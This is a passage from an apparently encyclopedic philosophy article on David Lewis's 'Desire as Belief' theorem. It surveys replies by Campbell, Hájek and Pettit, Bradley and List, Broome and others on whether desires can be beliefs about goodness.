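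Lewis had a different complaint, which Campbell (2017) reconstructs in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*. On this reconstruction, Lewis held that Price's version amounts to a view he called Desire by Necessity, which says that V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. The view implies that rational people who start with the same credences and receive the same evidence will all want the same things. Lewis called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form", and did not try to refute it.

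If rationality requires everyone to want whatever is objectively good, it gives everyone the same final end. This is one of the most ambitious forms of the substantive view. The theorem gives no reason to reject it, though Lewis may have thought it too implausible to need refuting, as Campbell suggests.

Campbell also thinks the original argument begs the question. If the first claim is true, he argues, a person's credence that A is good must always equal her credence that something good happens, supposing A. Vera could then never have the credences in the table, because learning A could not change her credence that A is good. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability. Campbell replies that those earlier results are controversial. The defender of the first claim still faces an awkward question,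 because if "it would be good for John to come" is an ordinary proposition, Vera's friend should be able to tell her that either it or "John will come" is true, and her credences should respond in the usual way.

### If "good" works like "here"

Lewis assumes that "A is good" expresses the same proposition for everyone at all times. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) suggest that what "good" expresses may instead change with a person's state of mind, just as what "here" refers to changes with the speaker's location. Vera's credence in Lewis's fixed proposition rises to 2/3 when she hears from her friend. But if her new state of mind also changes what "good" expresses, her desire has to match her credence in a new proposition instead, and that credence may still be 1/2.

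Lewis had foreseen this and thought it "too easy". Whatever number measures a person's desire, we can usually find some proposition in which the person has exactly that credence. The proposition might be about tomorrow's weather, and then we would have no reason to say that it is about what is good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that some well-known theories of ethics specify the proposition. According to what G. E. Moore called subjectivism, a person who says that something is good expresses the belief that she approves of it. Many philosophers also think that the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences. On that theory, what is right for Vera depends partly on what she believes, even if what is good does not.

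If "good" only reports the speaker's approval, people who argue about what is good don't contradict each other. Vera approves of John's coming and her sister disapproves, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that they can still argue usefully if each assumes that they are alike, so that any difference shows one of them has gone wrong. Two sisters planning a party may be alike in this way, but a man who wants revenge need not assume that he is like his critics, and under this theory his critics have no other way to show that he is mistaken. Hájek and Pettit allow that escaping the theorem in this way may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view, since he was mainly denying that beliefs about a world independent of our desires could require us to want anything.

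### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning of "good" fixed and divide each possibility into all the ordinary facts, such as who comes to the party and in what mood, and what is good or bad given those facts. If a person treats the two parts as independent, learning an ordinary fact never changes her beliefs about value. They prove that Lewis's first two claims can then both be true, as long as we apply them only to ordinary facts whose goodness is purely a question of value.

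A complete description of the evening qualifies because it leaves no ordinary facts open, but John's coming doesn't, because whether it would be good depends on his mood. Bradley and List think the first claim is least objectionable when restricted to complete descriptions. Ruth was uncertain about the value of something described this fully, since she knew exactly how a year spent translating a minor poet would go but not whether it would be worth doing.

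The friend's message to Vera makes fact and value depend on each other. Bradley and List accept that a person who learns such things can't satisfy both claims, but they think she then has no reason to accept the second. If John's coming is evidence about whether it is good that he comes, it is no surprise that Vera values it differently once he is there. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound", meaning that the contradiction appears only when one of its premises is implausible.

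Lewis had defended the second claim by saying that a fully specified possibility includes the truth about what is good in it. He said that if pain were the only good and we were all about to suffer excruciating pain for ever, that would be good. His actual opinion of pain, he said, made the case incredible but did not affect its value. Bradley and List answer that this settles the value of the facts in such a world, but not how we should value its standards of goodness. For example, someone who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres may prefer a world in which high-jumping counts for more in judging athletes, but may prefer the opposite if she unexpectedly becomes a fast runner.

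*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) rejects the second claim. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, a value measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and news that someone already knows has no value. A woman who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be excited to hear it, and the value of the news falls to zero as she becomes certain. This is true of news, but it seems a weak reply to Lewis. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the value changes only because we keep resetting the scale's zero to what she already expects. Her ranking of the possibilities can stay the same. Lewis's opponent wants to know how good her survival is, and we can measure that without moving the zero.

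### How sure and how good

The first claim also fails for a simpler reason, unrelated to changes of mind. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine sailing with two equally dear friends who fall overboard. If you are 90 per cent sure that saving the first friend would be good, then by the first claim saving her has a value of 0.9. Saving both can have a value of at most 1, so saving the second friend as well adds at most 0.1. But most people would think saving both is about twice as good as saving one. The claim fails here because it equates how sure a person is that something is good with how good she thinks it is.

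Some philosophers have tried to defend the first claim by changing the decision theory. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that Lewis's opponents could adopt a causal version, which counts only what an act would bring about and ignores what it is evidence for. They could also say the refutation applies only to impossibly idealised agents. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the example of the drowning friends is just as much of a problem for the simple causal version, because it still allows only two levels of goodness.

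Expected goodness solves this problem. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that how much a rational person wants something should equal its expected goodness, supposing it happens. If she is certain that saving one friend is good to degree 10 and saving both is good to degree 20, she wants the second twice as much, though she is equally certain about both.

Lewis's theorem doesn't refute this rule. The expected goodness of John's coming doesn't change when Vera's friend sends the message or when John arrives, because the calculation uses only what she would believe if he came. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Wedgwood's theory either, in which rational choices maximise the expectation of a special kind of goodness.

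Broome's rule may still be vulnerable to some theorems of this kind. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* shows that the rule and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Keeping the rule in nontrivial cases requires giving up at least one of the other conditions.

Broome thinks that Humeans should accept the rule too. They can say that a person's desires ultimately determine how good an outcome is, while their opponents say that something else does. Lewis's theorem is equally neutral, because its derivation doesn't depend on what "good" means. Piller notes that the theorem would also apply to an egoist who wanted things as much as she believed they were good for her. Bradley and Stefánsson make the same point about a person who wants things as much as she believes they will satisfy her desires. Graham Oddie thought that a sound version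 of Lewis's argument would be a serious problem for anyone who believes in objective value. If so, it is also a problem for a Humean who thinks that people should want things as much as they believe those things will satisfy them.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Some philosophers still hold that desires are beliefs. According to a review in *Mind*, the main thesis of Alex Gregory's 2021 book *Desire as Belief* is that wanting something is just having a certain kind of normative belief, which Gregory takes to be a belief about reasons. The review traces the idea to Aristotle and the Stoics. Lewis's theorem refutes such a view only if the view also holds that the strength of a desire equals the person's credence in one fixed proposition. Someone who identifies desires with beliefs could instead say that wanting something strongly is believing there is a strong reason for it, however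 confident one is in that belief.

On a rival view, a desire is more like a perception in which something appears good. Gregory argues that treating desires as beliefs better explains why they respond to evidence, and in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) replies on behalf of the perceptual view. Familiar cases support each side. Hume's man with the bad tooth stops wanting a dentist when he stops believing he needs one, as we would expect if the desire were a belief. But a smoker may still want a cigarette when she is convinced she has no good reason to have it, which fits the perceptual view better.
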